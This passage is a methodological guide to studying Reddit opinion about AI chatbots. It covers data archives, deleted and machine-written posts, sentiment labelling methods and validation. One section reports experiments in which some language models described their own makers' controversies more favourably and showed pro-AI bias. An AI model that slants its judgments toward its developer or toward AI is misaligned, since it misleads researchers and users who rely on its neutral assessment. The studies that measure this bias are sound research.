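The collection period has to begin well before the first event of interest and should be long enough to show what an ordinary month looks like. The Delft data start in October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, and the Drexel data start on the day of the release. How far back a team can go depends on where it gets the posts.

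Reddit's API, the official source, lets programs request posts, comments and votes. It works well only for recent material. It does not support searches by date range, and when *PETLP* (2025) used it in June 2023 to collect posts from 18 current-affairs forums, it returned very few from before January of that year. A team that begins a study of GPT-5's release a year afterwards can't rely on it.

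For years, researchers avoided the problem by using Pushshift, an independent archive that had copied Reddit continuously since 2015 and had also gathered earlier posts back to the site's start in 2005. *The Pushshift Reddit Dataset* (2020), which Savvas Zannettou of the Delft team co-wrote, describes 651 million posts and 5.6 billion comments up to 2019. Researchers could search the archive online or download it in monthly files, known as dumps. The archive was not quite complete, and *Digital Gatekeepers* lists the gaps: posts that Reddit flagged as spam, posts removed, edited or deleted before Pushshift copied them, and forums that Reddit had quarantined. Vote counts may also have changed after Pushshift copied them.

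In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API. Fortune (2023) reported that Steve Huffman, the chief executive, had promised researchers would keep free access. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) describes the change as part of a general retreat from free access that began when Twitter ended its own. Pushshift's public search closed, and according to Archive Team, a group that preserves websites, a notice telling people to check back in a few weeks replaced the search page. Fast Company Middle East reported complaints from researchers and moderators that the remaining free access was too limited. In August 2024 House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to Reddit about the restrictions on research.

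The dispute also affected the data. From 12 June 2023 many forums went private in protest, some for 48 hours and others indefinitely, and some moderators marked their forums' old posts as "removed". A dip in a chart in June 2023 may therefore be due only to the protest, not to any change in how people discussed chatbots.

Volunteers have kept the archives going. Copies of the old Pushshift files are shared on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing site for research data, and the Delft team took its posts from dumps there. The Drexel team used Pushshift together with Arctic Shift, which offers dumps, a limited search interface and a form for requesting data removal. Arctic Shift released its May 2026 dump on 11 June, according to GitPedia's *Arctic shift*.

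### What Reddit allows researchers now

Reddit still gives academics free access to its data, but only with its approval. Its *Responsible Builder Policy* requires anyone who wants data through the API to apply first, and *A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* (2025) reports that Reddit decides case by case. The rules for researchers cover only non-commercial work by people at accredited universities and members of the Reddit for Researchers programme. Commercial users need written permission.

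Approved researchers may keep copies of Reddit data only as long as the project strictly needs them, and must re-run their queries on the latest data so that their findings exclude posts people have since deleted. Nobody may share the data, or use it to train machine learning models, without written approval. The rules also forbid inferring sensitive facts about members, such as their health, politics or sexual orientation, and matching accounts with identities elsewhere.

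Under these rules, a team that wants to fine-tune a classifier on Reddit posts, as the Drexel team did with six models, now needs written approval. The ban on inferring users' politics removes one way to find out whose opinions a forum represents. The ban on sharing posts makes studies harder to check. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026) explains that other researchers would have to download its posts again from their URLs, and some users may have deleted theirs by then. A repeat of the study would start from a smaller and slightly different corpus.

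It is hard to tell how well the official route works. OpenMined, which is building the programme with Reddit, reports in *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* that the beta has dozens of participants, some of them studying the detection of AI-written content. Snurb (2025), in *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data*, summarises a conference talk by Ari Stillman, who said that the promised programme had not materialised and that scholars were sharing dumps and scraping the site instead. Both accounts may be accurate, since a programme with a few dozen places would exclude most applicants.

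The policy doesn't mention independent archives. Its ban on sharing seems to cover the people who publish dumps, but a university's lawyers would need to advise on whether it also binds a researcher who downloads one without using Reddit's API. A team that uses a dump can at least follow the spirit of the rules by checking which posts still exist before it publishes, and by paraphrasing posts instead of quoting them, as the Delft team did, so that nobody can find the authors through a search engine.

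### Deleted and removed posts

Deleted and removed posts made up 21% of the Delft team's collection. Researchers usually have to drop such posts because the text is gone, and using text that an author has withdrawn would raise ethical objections. But the missing posts may well differ from the rest.

Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, measured how often posts are deleted. In a March 2022 sample from 15 technology forums, such as r/Android and r/techsupport, users had deleted 20.0% of the posts within about five months and moderators had removed 38.1%, with some posts counted in both groups. Most deletions came within the first day or week. Reagle also interviewed 30 people who had deleted posts on forums for personal advice. Their reasons included not wanting the post on their profile, getting unhelpful or aggressive replies, and having solved their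 problem.

Someone who complains about a chatbot outage may delete the post the next morning. Hostile replies also give people a reason to delete criticism. A user who criticises a product in its own forum may get forty of them, while a user who praises the product doesn't have that reason to take a post down.

The Delft figure of 21% is lower than Reagle's 38.1%, which counts only removals by moderators. Chatbot forums may have more lenient moderators. The archives could also explain the difference, because they often copied a post within a day of its being posted, before a moderator or the author had removed it. If so, some of the 668,063 surviving posts no longer exist on Reddit. The number of deleted posts in a corpus would then depend on how quickly the archive copied posts, which may have changed between 2022 and 2025, when one archive took over from another.

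Moderators do most of the content moderation on Reddit without the company's involvement, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report*, a 2023 filing in California. Few would delete criticism openly, but a rule against "low-effort" or repetitive posts can also remove it after a bad release, when hundreds of people post the same complaint. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens on chatbot forums.

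Moderators may also gather complaints in a single thread. Suppose a forum's moderators, tired of posts about usage limits, pin a thread headed "Usage limits: discuss here" and remove new posts on the subject. The next week, 300 angry complaints that would have been separate posts appear as comments under one neutral post. A study that analyzes only posts would show complaints about limits collapsing in the week they were most numerous. To catch this, a team can list each forum's pinned threads and rule changes during the study period, plot the number of posts removed each week beside the sentiment line, and treat with suspicion any week in which removals jump.

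### Machine-written posts

Chatbots may have written some of the remaining posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues list this as a limitation and say they can't reliably identify such posts. Other researchers have tried to estimate how many there are across Reddit.

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) collected 38 million comments and 4 million posts, dated 2022 to 2024, from 51 large subreddits ranging from r/worldnews to r/teenagers. They ran the posts and comments through Fast-DetectGPT, a program that uses a small language model to calculate how probable a text's wording is and compares that with the probability of altered versions. Chatbots tend to produce likely words, so the difference is usually larger for their text than for human writing. The program converts the difference into a probability that a machine wrote the text.

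La Cava and colleagues counted a text as machine-written only if that probability was at least 0.99, and considered only texts of at least 250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Even so, machine-written comments reached 8.46% in r/teenagers in February 2023, 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice and 6.33% in r/askscience in July 2023. They never exceeded 1.28% in r/politics. The share was much smaller in most forums and months. About 2% of active users wrote all the detected comments.

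The threshold and the length rule both lower the estimate. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled the estimate. The length rule left only 9 million of the 38 million comments, so the study can't show how many short comments come from machines, and short comments are the easiest to post in bulk. The highest peak, however, is less convincing than the others. The program had flagged text in r/teenagers even before ChatGPT existed, and when the team read some of it, they found unpunctuated, repetitive messages of very low quality, which they suspect came from older text generators.

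In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a different detector on millions of human and machine texts and ran it on 982,440 Reddit comments. The share it flagged as machine-written rose from 1.31% in January 2022 to 2.45% in July 2024. On the blogging site Medium and the question-and-answer site Quora, the share rose from about 2% to 37–39% by October 2024.

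The Reddit figures need correcting, because the detector also flagged 1.70% of Reddit texts that people had certainly written. If it catches about 98% of machine text, as its accuracy in tests suggests, the true share in July 2024 was roughly

(0.0245 − 0.0170) / (0.98 − 0.0170) ≈ 0.008

or 0.8%. Using the January 2022 figure as the false-alarm rate instead gives about 1.2%. Either way, about one comment in a hundred was machine-written.

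La Cava and colleagues later found that this average hides large differences between forums. They also compared votes for machine-written and human comments in 102 combinations of forum and month. The scores differed reliably in 26, and the machine-written comments scored higher in 25 of those, so counting upvotes would not filter them out. Neither data set goes beyond 2024, and neither separately measures the chatbot forums, where members are surely more likely than most people to have a chatbot draft their posts.

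A machine-written post may still express a real opinion. Someone who asks ChatGPT to tidy up a complaint about ChatGPT is still complaining, and someone writing in a second language may do so routinely. A post that a company or a fan has planted to look like an ordinary customer's is more harmful to opinion research, and detectors of machine text don't help with it because a person may well have written it.

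### Planted posts, and praise that only looked planted

Even a few planted posts can distort the measured sentiment. If 20% of genuine posts are positive, and 3% of the collection is planted praise, the positive share becomes 0.97 × 20% + 3% = 22.4%, a rise of 2.4 percentage points. Studies report changes of about this size around model releases.

Spotting such posts by eye is unreliable, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, found in September 2025. He was reading r/Claudecode, a forum for users of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and it was full of praise for Codex, the rival tool that OpenAI had launched in May. So many members were announcing their move to Codex that one asked whether it was possible to switch without posting about it, according to a report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Says Bots Are Making Social Media Feel 'Fake'*.

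Altman wrote on X that his reaction was to "assume it's all fake/bots", although he knew that Codex was growing strongly and that the trend was real. *Sam Altman says people are starting to talk like AI* (Lake, 2025) reports his explanations that real people had picked up the habits of chatbot prose, that very active internet users tend to change their minds together and swing between despair and excitement, and that social platforms reward whatever gets attention. He also said that he was suspicious because other companies had planted posts against OpenAI, and that some bots were probably involved.

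Altman had an interest in the praise being genuine, and he offered no figures. But he could see how many people used Codex, which a researcher looking only at the forum can't, and the praise still seemed fake to him at first. A researcher who deleted every post that sounded fake would have removed what Altman believed was a real shift in opinion.

The thread also shows a problem with product forums. Posts in the forum for Anthropic's Claude Code praised OpenAI's tool, so a study that assigned each post to its forum's product would have counted that praise in favour of Claude Code.

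A team should remove posts by rules that don't depend on how the posts sound. It can drop near-identical texts, as Koonchanok and colleagues did with tweets, and leave out automated accounts, which Reddit now requires to register and carry a label. It can also count each author only once a week, so that one busy account can't shift the trend, and repeat the analysis without accounts only a few days old. If the positive share falls by several points without the new accounts, the team should read their posts before publishing either figure.

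## Labelling each post as positive, negative or neutral

People cannot carefully read 185,000 posts, so a program has to label them. The oldest method uses a lexicon, a list that gives each word a fixed positive or negative value, and adds up the values of the words in a post. A fine-tuned classifier is a language model that researchers have trained further on posts labelled by people. An LLM annotator is a large language model, often one that also runs a chatbot, that labels posts by following written instructions. The choice of method and the way a team sets it up can both change a study's result.

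### Adding up word values

The best-known lexicon method for social media is VADER, which *Analyzing User Perceptions of Large Language Models (LLMs) on Reddit* (2025) applies to 10,733 entries about ChatGPT and DeepSeek. To build it, Hutto and Gilbert (*VADER*, 2014) collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons and abbreviations such as "LOL". They paid ten people to rate each one, without context, from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). They kept about 7,500 whose average rating was not zero and whose individual ratings did not vary too widely. "Great" has a value of 3.1, "good" 1.9, "okay" 0.9, "sucks" −1.5 and "horrible" −2.5.

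A plain sum of these values would treat "good" and "not good" alike, so VADER also applies some rules. Two people worked them out by reading 800 tweets, and the team then set the size of most adjustments by asking 30 raters to score altered versions of the same tweets. The program's published code, Hutto, Klein and colleagues' *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, contains these rules among others:

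- A word such as "really" directly before a listed word strengthens it by 0.293, and a word such as "slightly" weakens it by the same amount.
- Capital letters strengthen a listed word by 0.733, unless the whole text is in capitals.
- A negation such as "not" among the three preceding words multiplies the value by −0.74.
- If the text contains "but", values before it count half and values after it count one and a half times.
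- Each exclamation mark, up to four, strengthens the total by 0.292.

The program then squeezes the sum into a score between −1 and 1:

score = sum / √(sum² + 15)

Suppose a teacher writes, "ChatGPT used to be really great for lesson plans! Since the update it mixes up my two classes, and the plans are not good." Only two of these words, "great" and "good", have a sentiment value.

really great: 3.1 + 0.293 = 3.393

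not good: 1.9 × (−0.74) = −1.406

exclamation mark: 0.292

sum = 3.393 − 1.406 + 0.292 = 2.279

score = 2.279 / √(2.279² + 15) = 0.51

VADER labels the post positive, although a reader would call it a complaint. It gives "used to be" no value, so it counts praise for the old version as praise for the present one. It also gives no value to the mixed-up classes, which are what the teacher is complaining about. If she had joined the two halves with "but" and left out the exclamation mark, the sum would have been 3.393 × 0.5 − 1.406 × 1.5 = −0.41 and the score −0.11.

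Whether −0.11 is negative depends on the cut-offs. Hutto and Gilbert count a score above 0.05 as positive and one below −0.05 as negative, and these are the usual values. But *About the Scoring*, a page of vaderSentiment's documentation, gives 0.5 and −0.5, which would make this post neutral. A post whose only listed word is "good" scores 0.44, so it is positive under the first pair and neutral under the second. Under the first pair, almost any listed word makes a post positive or negative. Two studies that both use VADER can therefore report very different neutral shares, so a paper should state its cut-offs.

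Long posts can also get misleadingly extreme scores. The documentation describes the score as a measure for a sentence, but a forum post may have thirty sentences. Because the program adds up the values of the words, a post that contains "good" five times scores 0.93, close to the maximum, even if each remark was mild. Scoring each sentence separately and averaging the results avoids this.

Hutto and Gilbert reported an F1 of 0.96 for VADER on 4,200 tweets, against 0.84 for an individual human rater, taking the average of 20 raters as the correct answer. That is a high score for a word list, but it holds for the tone of short tweets. Posts about chatbots are longer, and many of them complain by describing what happened, without using emotional words.

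### Training a classifier on labelled examples

A classifier such as RoBERTa learns in two stages. In pretraining, its developers hide some of the words in a very large amount of ordinary text and adjust the model until it predicts them well. The model has to use the surrounding words to do this, so it represents "great" after "used to be" with different numbers from "great" alone. In fine-tuning, researchers add a final layer that turns those numbers into a probability for each label. They run labelled posts through the model in small batches and adjust it after each batch to make the correct labels more probable. They hold back some labelled posts to decide when to stop training and to test the finished classifier.

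Pessianzadeh and colleagues trained six such models to recognise trust and distrust, using 1,807 posts for training, 259 to decide when to stop training and 517 for testing. RoBERTa did best, with an F1 of 0.71. SocBERT, which might have been expected to suit Reddit because it was pretrained on social media text, scored 0.66. The team's 2025 preprint reports a learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment during training, of 0.01. This is several hundred times the usual value for such models and may be a misprint. If it isn't, the six models could probably have done better with a lower rate.

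Many teams skip the labelling and download a classifier that someone else has trained, usually on reviews or tweets, which differ from forum posts. Reviews all judge something, so a model trained to predict star ratings can't sensibly label a post that asks how to export a conversation. A model trained on tweets has had few training examples like a six-paragraph account of a failed coding session. *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?* (Burnham, 2024) mentions a study that used a classifier trained on product reviews to measure civility on social media. Such a classifier still returns a confident label for every post, so researchers won't notice the mismatch until they label a few hundred posts from the forum themselves and compare.

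The training labels matter as much as the texts. For *Benchmarking ChatGPT and DeepSeek in April 2025*, Alhusseini and Feizi-Derakhshi (2025) collected 4,000 Google Play Store reviews of the two apps and trained two neural networks on them. The better network reached an accuracy of 96.41%. But the labels came from TextBlob, another lexicon method, so this figure measures how often the network's output matched TextBlob's. If both misread a sarcastic review in the same way, the network's answer counted as correct. The team also duplicated reviews from the rarer classes to make all three classes the same size before splitting off the test set, so copies of the same review could appear in both the training and test sets. The star ratings that came with the reviews, chosen by the reviewers themselves, would have been better labels than TextBlob's.

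### Writing instructions for a language model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. If the text so far consists of labelling instructions and a post, the likely next word is a label. Researchers therefore need no training data, but they have to write instructions that answer the questions a human labeller would ask. The table shows the parts of a prompt for labelling posts about Claude, with invented wording.

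| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Target | Label the author's opinion of Claude. Ignore opinions of other products and of people. |
| Definitions | Negative: the author criticises Claude or reports a bad experience with it. |
| Rules for hard cases | A question is neutral unless it reports an experience. Label sarcastic praise as negative. |
| Examples | "Third outage this week. Love paying for this." Negative. |
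| Output format | Answer with one word: positive, neutral or negative. |

A post's "sentiment" can mean its emotional tone or its author's stance towards a particular target, so the wording of the prompt matters. Burnham gave 2,390 tweets about politicians, which people had labelled for support or opposition, to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. He asked each model separately for the tweets' sentiment, their emotional tone and the author's stance. All three matched the human labels best when he asked for stance. Their "sentiment" labels mostly followed emotional tone, and he estimates that asking for sentiment to measure opinion gives the right label at most about two-thirds of the time.

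Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the rules for hard cases matter. They first labelled posts with a simple prompt, then drew 50 posts labelled positive, 50 neutral and 50 negative. Three people labelled these 150 posts again, and by majority vote only 26 were positive, 42 were negative and 82 were neutral. So at least 24 of the simple prompt's 50 positive labels were wrong.

The team's final prompt labels posts neutral by default. Release notes, benchmark results, tutorials and excitement about trying something are neutral unless the poster reports an actual experience or opinion. With these rules, about a third of the program's positive labels were wrong, down from at least 48%. The team doesn't report whether it wrote the rules before or after seeing the human labels. If it was after, the reported F1 of 0.82 is probably a little too high, because the team used the same posts to improve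 the prompt and to test it. A team can avoid this problem by labelling two samples and using the second only to test the final prompt.

The Delft prompt contains no examples, but it instructs the model to give a short reason with each label. These reasons help people find unclear instructions, though a stated reason may not be what determined the label.

Labels are easier to reproduce if the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each word, is set to 0, as both the Delft and Drexel teams did. The model then always chooses the most likely word. It can still give a different answer on other hardware when two labels are almost equally likely, so a team should also keep the complete output. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that companies may change the models they host without announcing it, and recommends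 recording the model version and the prompt text. The Delft team ran gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, on its own machines, so no company could change its copy and no Reddit user's post was sent to an AI company.

If a team runs a study for years and labels each month's posts with the newest model at the time, a change of model may look like a change of opinion. Relabelling the whole period with one fixed version is safer.

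### Comparing the methods on the same posts

The Drexel team's comparison is the most useful for a chatbot study because every model labelled the same 517 Reddit posts as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. The table gives F1 scores from the team's 2025 preprint for some of the language models. RoBERTa, the best fine-tuned classifier, scored 0.71.

| Model | Without examples | With two examples per label |
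|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-2-27b | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| GPT-oss | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.57 | 0.68 |

Examples helped the weaker models most. Mixtral gained eleven points from eight example posts, which took almost no effort to write, while Llama-4-Maverick did slightly worse with them. Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on the 1,807 training posts raised its score without examples from 0.67 to 0.76, but that was no better than GPT-4.1-mini without fine-tuning.

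With 517 test posts and about 78% of labels correct, the margin of error is roughly ±3.6 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish GPT-4.1-mini from the next few models. The team also chose the best of 28 combinations of language model and prompt using the test posts themselves, which tends to favour combinations that scored well by luck. The gap between the top score of 0.78 and RoBERTa's 0.71 is less likely to be due to chance. It may be partly because the team used two language models to preselect the posts, since posts chosen that way are probably easier for other language models too.

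A newer or larger model doesn't necessarily score higher. GPT-5 scored lower than the older GPT-4.1-mini. The human labels may limit the scores, because in the preprint the five people who labelled each post agreed with its majority label only 70% of the time on average. If a model already matches the majority label more often than a typical labeller does, a more capable model has little room to improve on it.

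All the models did much better on clear opinions than on mixed ones. GPT-4.1-mini with examples scored 0.86 on distrust, 0.81 on trust, 0.63 on posts that expressed neither and 0.33 on posts that expressed both. Only 141 posts in the labelled sample expressed both, so there were few to learn or choose examples from, and people also struggle with them.

### When wording or model changes the result

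Two researchers can give the same model instructions that mean the same thing and get different labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tests this with a prompt about investors. Replacing words with synonyms changed the results by 3.23 percentage points, which could be chance. Rearranging the clauses produced results 8 to 28 points away from those of the other versions, and turning verbs into nouns moved the results 16.5 points from the original. These differences don't apply directly to forum posts about chatbots, but the larger ones far exceed most of the shifts in opinion that chatbot studies report.

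*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) finds the same instability mainly in tasks that require interpretation, where the answer depends on where a category ends, rather than in factual tasks. One such task is deciding whether a complaint about usage limits is an opinion of the chatbot. The paper argues that researchers should treat LLM labels as a distribution of results over many possible wordings, rather than as one fixed answer.

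*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) applies 64 versions of a prompt to each text and measures how evenly the resulting labels split. The labels generally varied more on texts about which people disagreed. A team can therefore label a sample of a thousand posts with five or six prompt wordings and have people read the posts that receive different labels. The instructions probably don't cover these posts properly.

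The choice of language model can also affect a study's results. *The signal is the ceiling* (2026) cites work by Yang and colleagues, who compared language models on the data of fourteen published studies. Pairs of models agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.16 and 0.69. Changing the model often changed the estimated effects and sometimes changed whether a finding was statistically significant.

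If a prompt always overstates the share of negative posts by about five percentage points, the error largely cancels out when a team compares the weeks before and after a release, unless the mix of posts also changes. After a release, a forum fills up with questions, links and announcements, which are the posts on which prompts differ most. A team should therefore repeat its main comparison with a second prompt wording and a second model, and report the result as uncertain if it changes direction.

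### Whether a model favours its maker

Most LLMs used to label posts are made by companies whose products the posts discuss. The Drexel and Delft teams each used an OpenAI model. Such a model could label complaints about its own maker as less negative than they are.

Nobody seems to have tested whether models favour their own makers when labelling posts, but related behaviour has been tested. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning that the researchers fixed the analysis in advance. They had 21 models from seven companies discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompt templates. Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than other models did. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no such tendency. The effect on labelling may be smaller, because choosing one of three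 labels leaves much less room for tact than advising someone about a news story.

A second experiment, in *Value Leakage* (2026), is closer to labelling because the answer is a number. Models read a social media post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can, and estimated how likely AGI was to come from language models. The company tagged in the post varied. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 gave the same estimate when the post tagged their developer, OpenAI, as when it tagged other companies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when the post tagged its developer, Google, which is the opposite of favouritism.

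Language models may also be biased in favour of AI in general. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that models' salary estimates rose by about 10% when only the job title was changed, from an ordinary one to an AI one. A similar bias in labelling would make every chatbot look better liked than it is, and comparisons between chatbots wouldn't reveal it.

The Delft results don't seem to reflect a bias toward OpenAI, whose model labelled the posts. The model recorded a worsening trend for OpenAI and an improving one for Anthropic, so if its labels were biased toward OpenAI, the true gap would be wider. But the team checked the labels for all companies together, and 150 posts are too few to check each company separately.

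To test whether a model's labels depend on which chatbot a post names, a team could take 500 posts that name only ChatGPT, replace the name with "Claude", and label both versions. The opinions are identical, so if the positive share falls from 20% to 16%, the labels depend on the name. The team would have to leave out posts that mention features only one product has. Running the test with models from two companies would show whether each model labels posts about its own company's chatbot more positively.

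### Posts that programs get wrong

The Delft team's published scores are detailed enough to reconstruct most of the program's errors. It mislabelled 27 of the 150 posts. It labelled 21 posts positive or negative that people had called neutral, and four posts neutral that people had called positive or negative. In the other two, it confused positive with negative. The Drexel errors described earlier follow a similar pattern, so good LLM annotators seem to make most of their mistakes in deciding whether a post expresses an opinion at all.

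Sarcasm causes more serious errors because it reverses the label. "Great, it deleted my essay again, I love the future" contains two strongly positive words, and VADER would score it near the top of its scale. Forum users are sarcastic mostly when they are annoyed, so these errors make opinion look more positive than it is. If a program labels four sarcastic complaints in every hundred posts as positive, the positive share rises by four percentage points and the negative share falls by four.

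Language models recognise much of the sarcasm in posts, but a team has to decide how to label it. Kilian and Kleffmann (2026), in *LLM-Based vs. Lexicon-Based Sentiment Signals for Tail-Risk Detection in Meme Stocks*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate 623,360 Reddit entries about three companies' shares. Besides tone and expectations about the share price, the model scored each entry's sarcasm from 0 to 1. For one of their measures, they multiplied each entry's value by one minus the sarcasm score. This moves sarcastic praise towards zero, even though the writer meant something negative. They did not compare the scores with human labels, so nobody knows how well the model spotted sarcasm. For a chatbot study, it is simpler to tell the model to label what the writer means and to include two or three sarcastic examples from the forum. The Delft prompt's instruction to use only explicit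 evidence and treat jokes as neutral probably pushes some sarcastic complaints into the neutral class.

Jargon causes the most trouble for lexicons. Programmers "kill" a process without meaning anything negative, and a word list from 2014 is unlikely to include "glazing", which users call a chatbot's flattery. A model described as "cooked" is done for. Language models handle established slang well, but a model's training may have ended before a term or product name appeared. Adding a short glossary to the prompt fixes that, and a forum's moderators can often suggest what to include.

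The sentiment of some posts is unclear without context. "This is what I pay $20 a month for" may be a boast or a complaint, depending on the screenshot below it. A program that reads only text has to guess or choose neutral. If a team labels comments together with their threads, the prompt should specify that the label is for the commenter's view only, since a labeller may otherwise label the opinion of the person the commenter is arguing with. Nearly all of Kilian and Kleffmann's entries were comments, which the model apparently read without the rest of the thread.

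They also cut each entry to its first 400 characters, about 70 words, to save computing time. This matters little for one-line remarks about shares. But a long complaint about a chatbot typically begins by showing that the writer likes the product, and has perhaps subscribed since the first month, recommended it to colleagues and used it for two successful projects. The cut can therefore remove the complaint itself. RoBERTa also has a limit, about 380 words, and many programs drop the rest without warning. ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, can take several thousand words and scored 0.70 in the Drexel test, almost the same as RoBERTa. A team that has to shorten posts should keep the end as well as the beginning. It should also count how many posts it cut, because the limit affects forums with longer posts more.

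### Which method to use

An LLM annotator is now the sensible first choice for most studies of chatbot opinion. It can judge a post's attitude to one named product and follow a rule for labelling questions, and it needs a few hundred labelled posts for checking instead of a few thousand for training. If other people are to repeat the study, an open-weight model run on the team's own machines is preferable, provided it labels the forum's posts about as well as hosted models do. Gemma, an open-weight model, came within two points of the best model in the Drexel test.

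Fine-tuning a smaller classifier is worthwhile when a team has a couple of thousand good labels and expects to label millions of texts, for example all the comments in its forums or a daily stream over several years. A small model labels texts quickly on modest hardware and doesn't change unless someone retrains it. However, it needs new labels whenever the forum's language or the definition of a label changes, and training on Reddit posts requires written approval from Reddit. A team without enough labels can have a language model label several thousand posts and train the small classifier on those, as long as it tests the classifier against labels made by people. Without that test, it would repeat the app-review study's mistake, even though its training labels would be better.

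VADER is useful for a first look at a new collection because it runs in seconds on a laptop, and anyone can trace a score back to the words that produced it. It can show that a forum's language became angrier in a given week. A study that uses VADER to determine which chatbot people prefer needs a hand-labelled sample of its posts to show that the tool works on them, and the teacher's post suggests that it often won't work.

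People may be the best labellers for a small study. According to the methodological guide, manual labelling can be cheaper than setting up a language model when there are few texts. If two people each label all 600 posts in a study, at a minute per post, each spends ten hours and reads the whole dataset.

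## Checking the labels and computing the totals

After a program has labelled every post, a team can count the labels and publish the share for each one. The program's mistakes affect these shares, and so does the choice to count posts, authors or votes. To estimate the mistakes and correct for them, people have to read a few hundred of the posts.

### Drawing the validation sample

The team should draw these posts, known as the validation sample, after finalizing the prompt and only from the posts it will count. If the study leaves out bare links, the sample should too. The simplest method is to number the posts and pick with a random number generator, so that every post has the same chance of being chosen. The people who label the sample shouldn't see the program's labels, because they might go along with them.

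How many posts the sample needs depends on what the team wants to know. The usual formula for a share *p* with an error margin *e*, at 95% confidence, is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

Estimating a share to within five percentage points takes 384 posts in the worst case, when the share is 50%. Rahimzadeh and colleagues drew 397 by this rule when they checked how well their program found the names of chatbots. But the margin applies only to a share of the whole sample. The precision for positive posts is calculated only from the posts the program labelled positive. If those make up a fifth of the collection, a random sample of 400 contains about 80 of them, and with a precision of 0.65 the margin is about ten points either way. Reducing it to five points would require 350 posts labelled positive, so the team would have to read about 1,750 posts.

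The team can read fewer posts by drawing the same number from each of the program's labels. With 150 from each, the margin of error for the positive posts is under eight points, and one person can read all 450 in seven and a half hours at a minute a post. But the sample won't have the same mix of labels as the collection, so the team has to record how many posts have each label in the full collection and weight the sample accordingly. In a collection the size of the Delft one, each positive post in the sample would stand for about 250 posts and each neutral one for about 520.

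A single sample for the whole study shows only how accurate the program is on average. A team comparing two chatbots, or the weeks before and after a release, needs a separate sample for each chatbot or period.

### Why several people should label each post

If one person labels the sample, the team can't tell the program's mistakes from that person's. Imagine that three people answer a yes-or-no question about each post, and each is right 85% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right in

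0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.94

or 94% of cases. Real mistakes aren't independent, since an ambiguous post tends to mislead everybody, so the gain is smaller than that. A second benefit is that the team learns how clear its own definitions are. In the Delft study the three possible pairs of readers had agreement scores (Krippendorff's alpha) of 0.77, 0.67 and 0.68. Had the team hired only two people, its reported agreement would have depended noticeably on which two.

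Three people choosing among three labels can each pick a different one. Someone then has to reread those posts and decide on a label, because they are the hardest ones and dropping them would make the program seem more accurate than it is.

That second reading should also cover some of the posts on which the labellers agreed. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a method for this. Two people label every post in the sample, and an expert reviews a random selection that includes most of the disagreements and a few of the agreements. Suppose two people label 450 posts and agree on 360 of them. The expert reviews a random 36 of those 360 and overrules the pair on four. Each reviewed post represents ten, so about 40 of the agreed labels are probably wrong. Reviewing only the disagreements would have missed these errors.

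Chew and Williams then use the expert's decisions to correct the ordinary labels, and the corrected labels to correct the program's. They tested this method on simulated data and on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Their method reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided that the ordinary labels were somewhat informative. They define the correct label as the one the expert procedure would give, which is sensible for opinions because nothing outside the procedure can determine the correct label.

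### Correcting the Delft totals

The Delft study shows how much a correction can matter. The table compares the program's labels on the 150 test posts with the majority labels of the three readers. The published scores leave a little doubt about how the wrong labels are distributed, and three versions of the table fit them. We show the middle one, but all three give the same rounded answer.

| | Program: negative | Program: neutral | Program: positive | Total |
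|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People: negative** | 40 | 1 | 1 | 42 |
| **People: neutral** | 10 | 61 | 11 | 82 |
| **People: positive** | 1 | 3 | 22 | 26 |
| **Total** | 51 | 65 | 34 | 150 |

Each column shows what the program's label was worth. Of the 51 posts it called negative, people called 40 negative, 10 neutral and one positive. If the same proportions hold in the full collection, where the program called 38% of posts negative, 42% neutral and 20% positive, the corrected shares are

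negative = 38% × 40/51 + 42% × 1/65 + 20% × 1/34 ≈ 31%

neutral = 38% × 10/51 + 42% × 61/65 + 20% × 11/34 ≈ 53%

positive = 38% × 1/51 + 42% × 3/65 + 20% × 22/34 ≈ 16%

Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not make this correction themselves. It is a new calculation from their published tables.

One of the main published findings holds up well. In the published figures, there are nearly twice as many negative posts as positive ones, and after the correction the ratio is still about two to one. The neutral share changes most, rising from under half of all posts to just over half.

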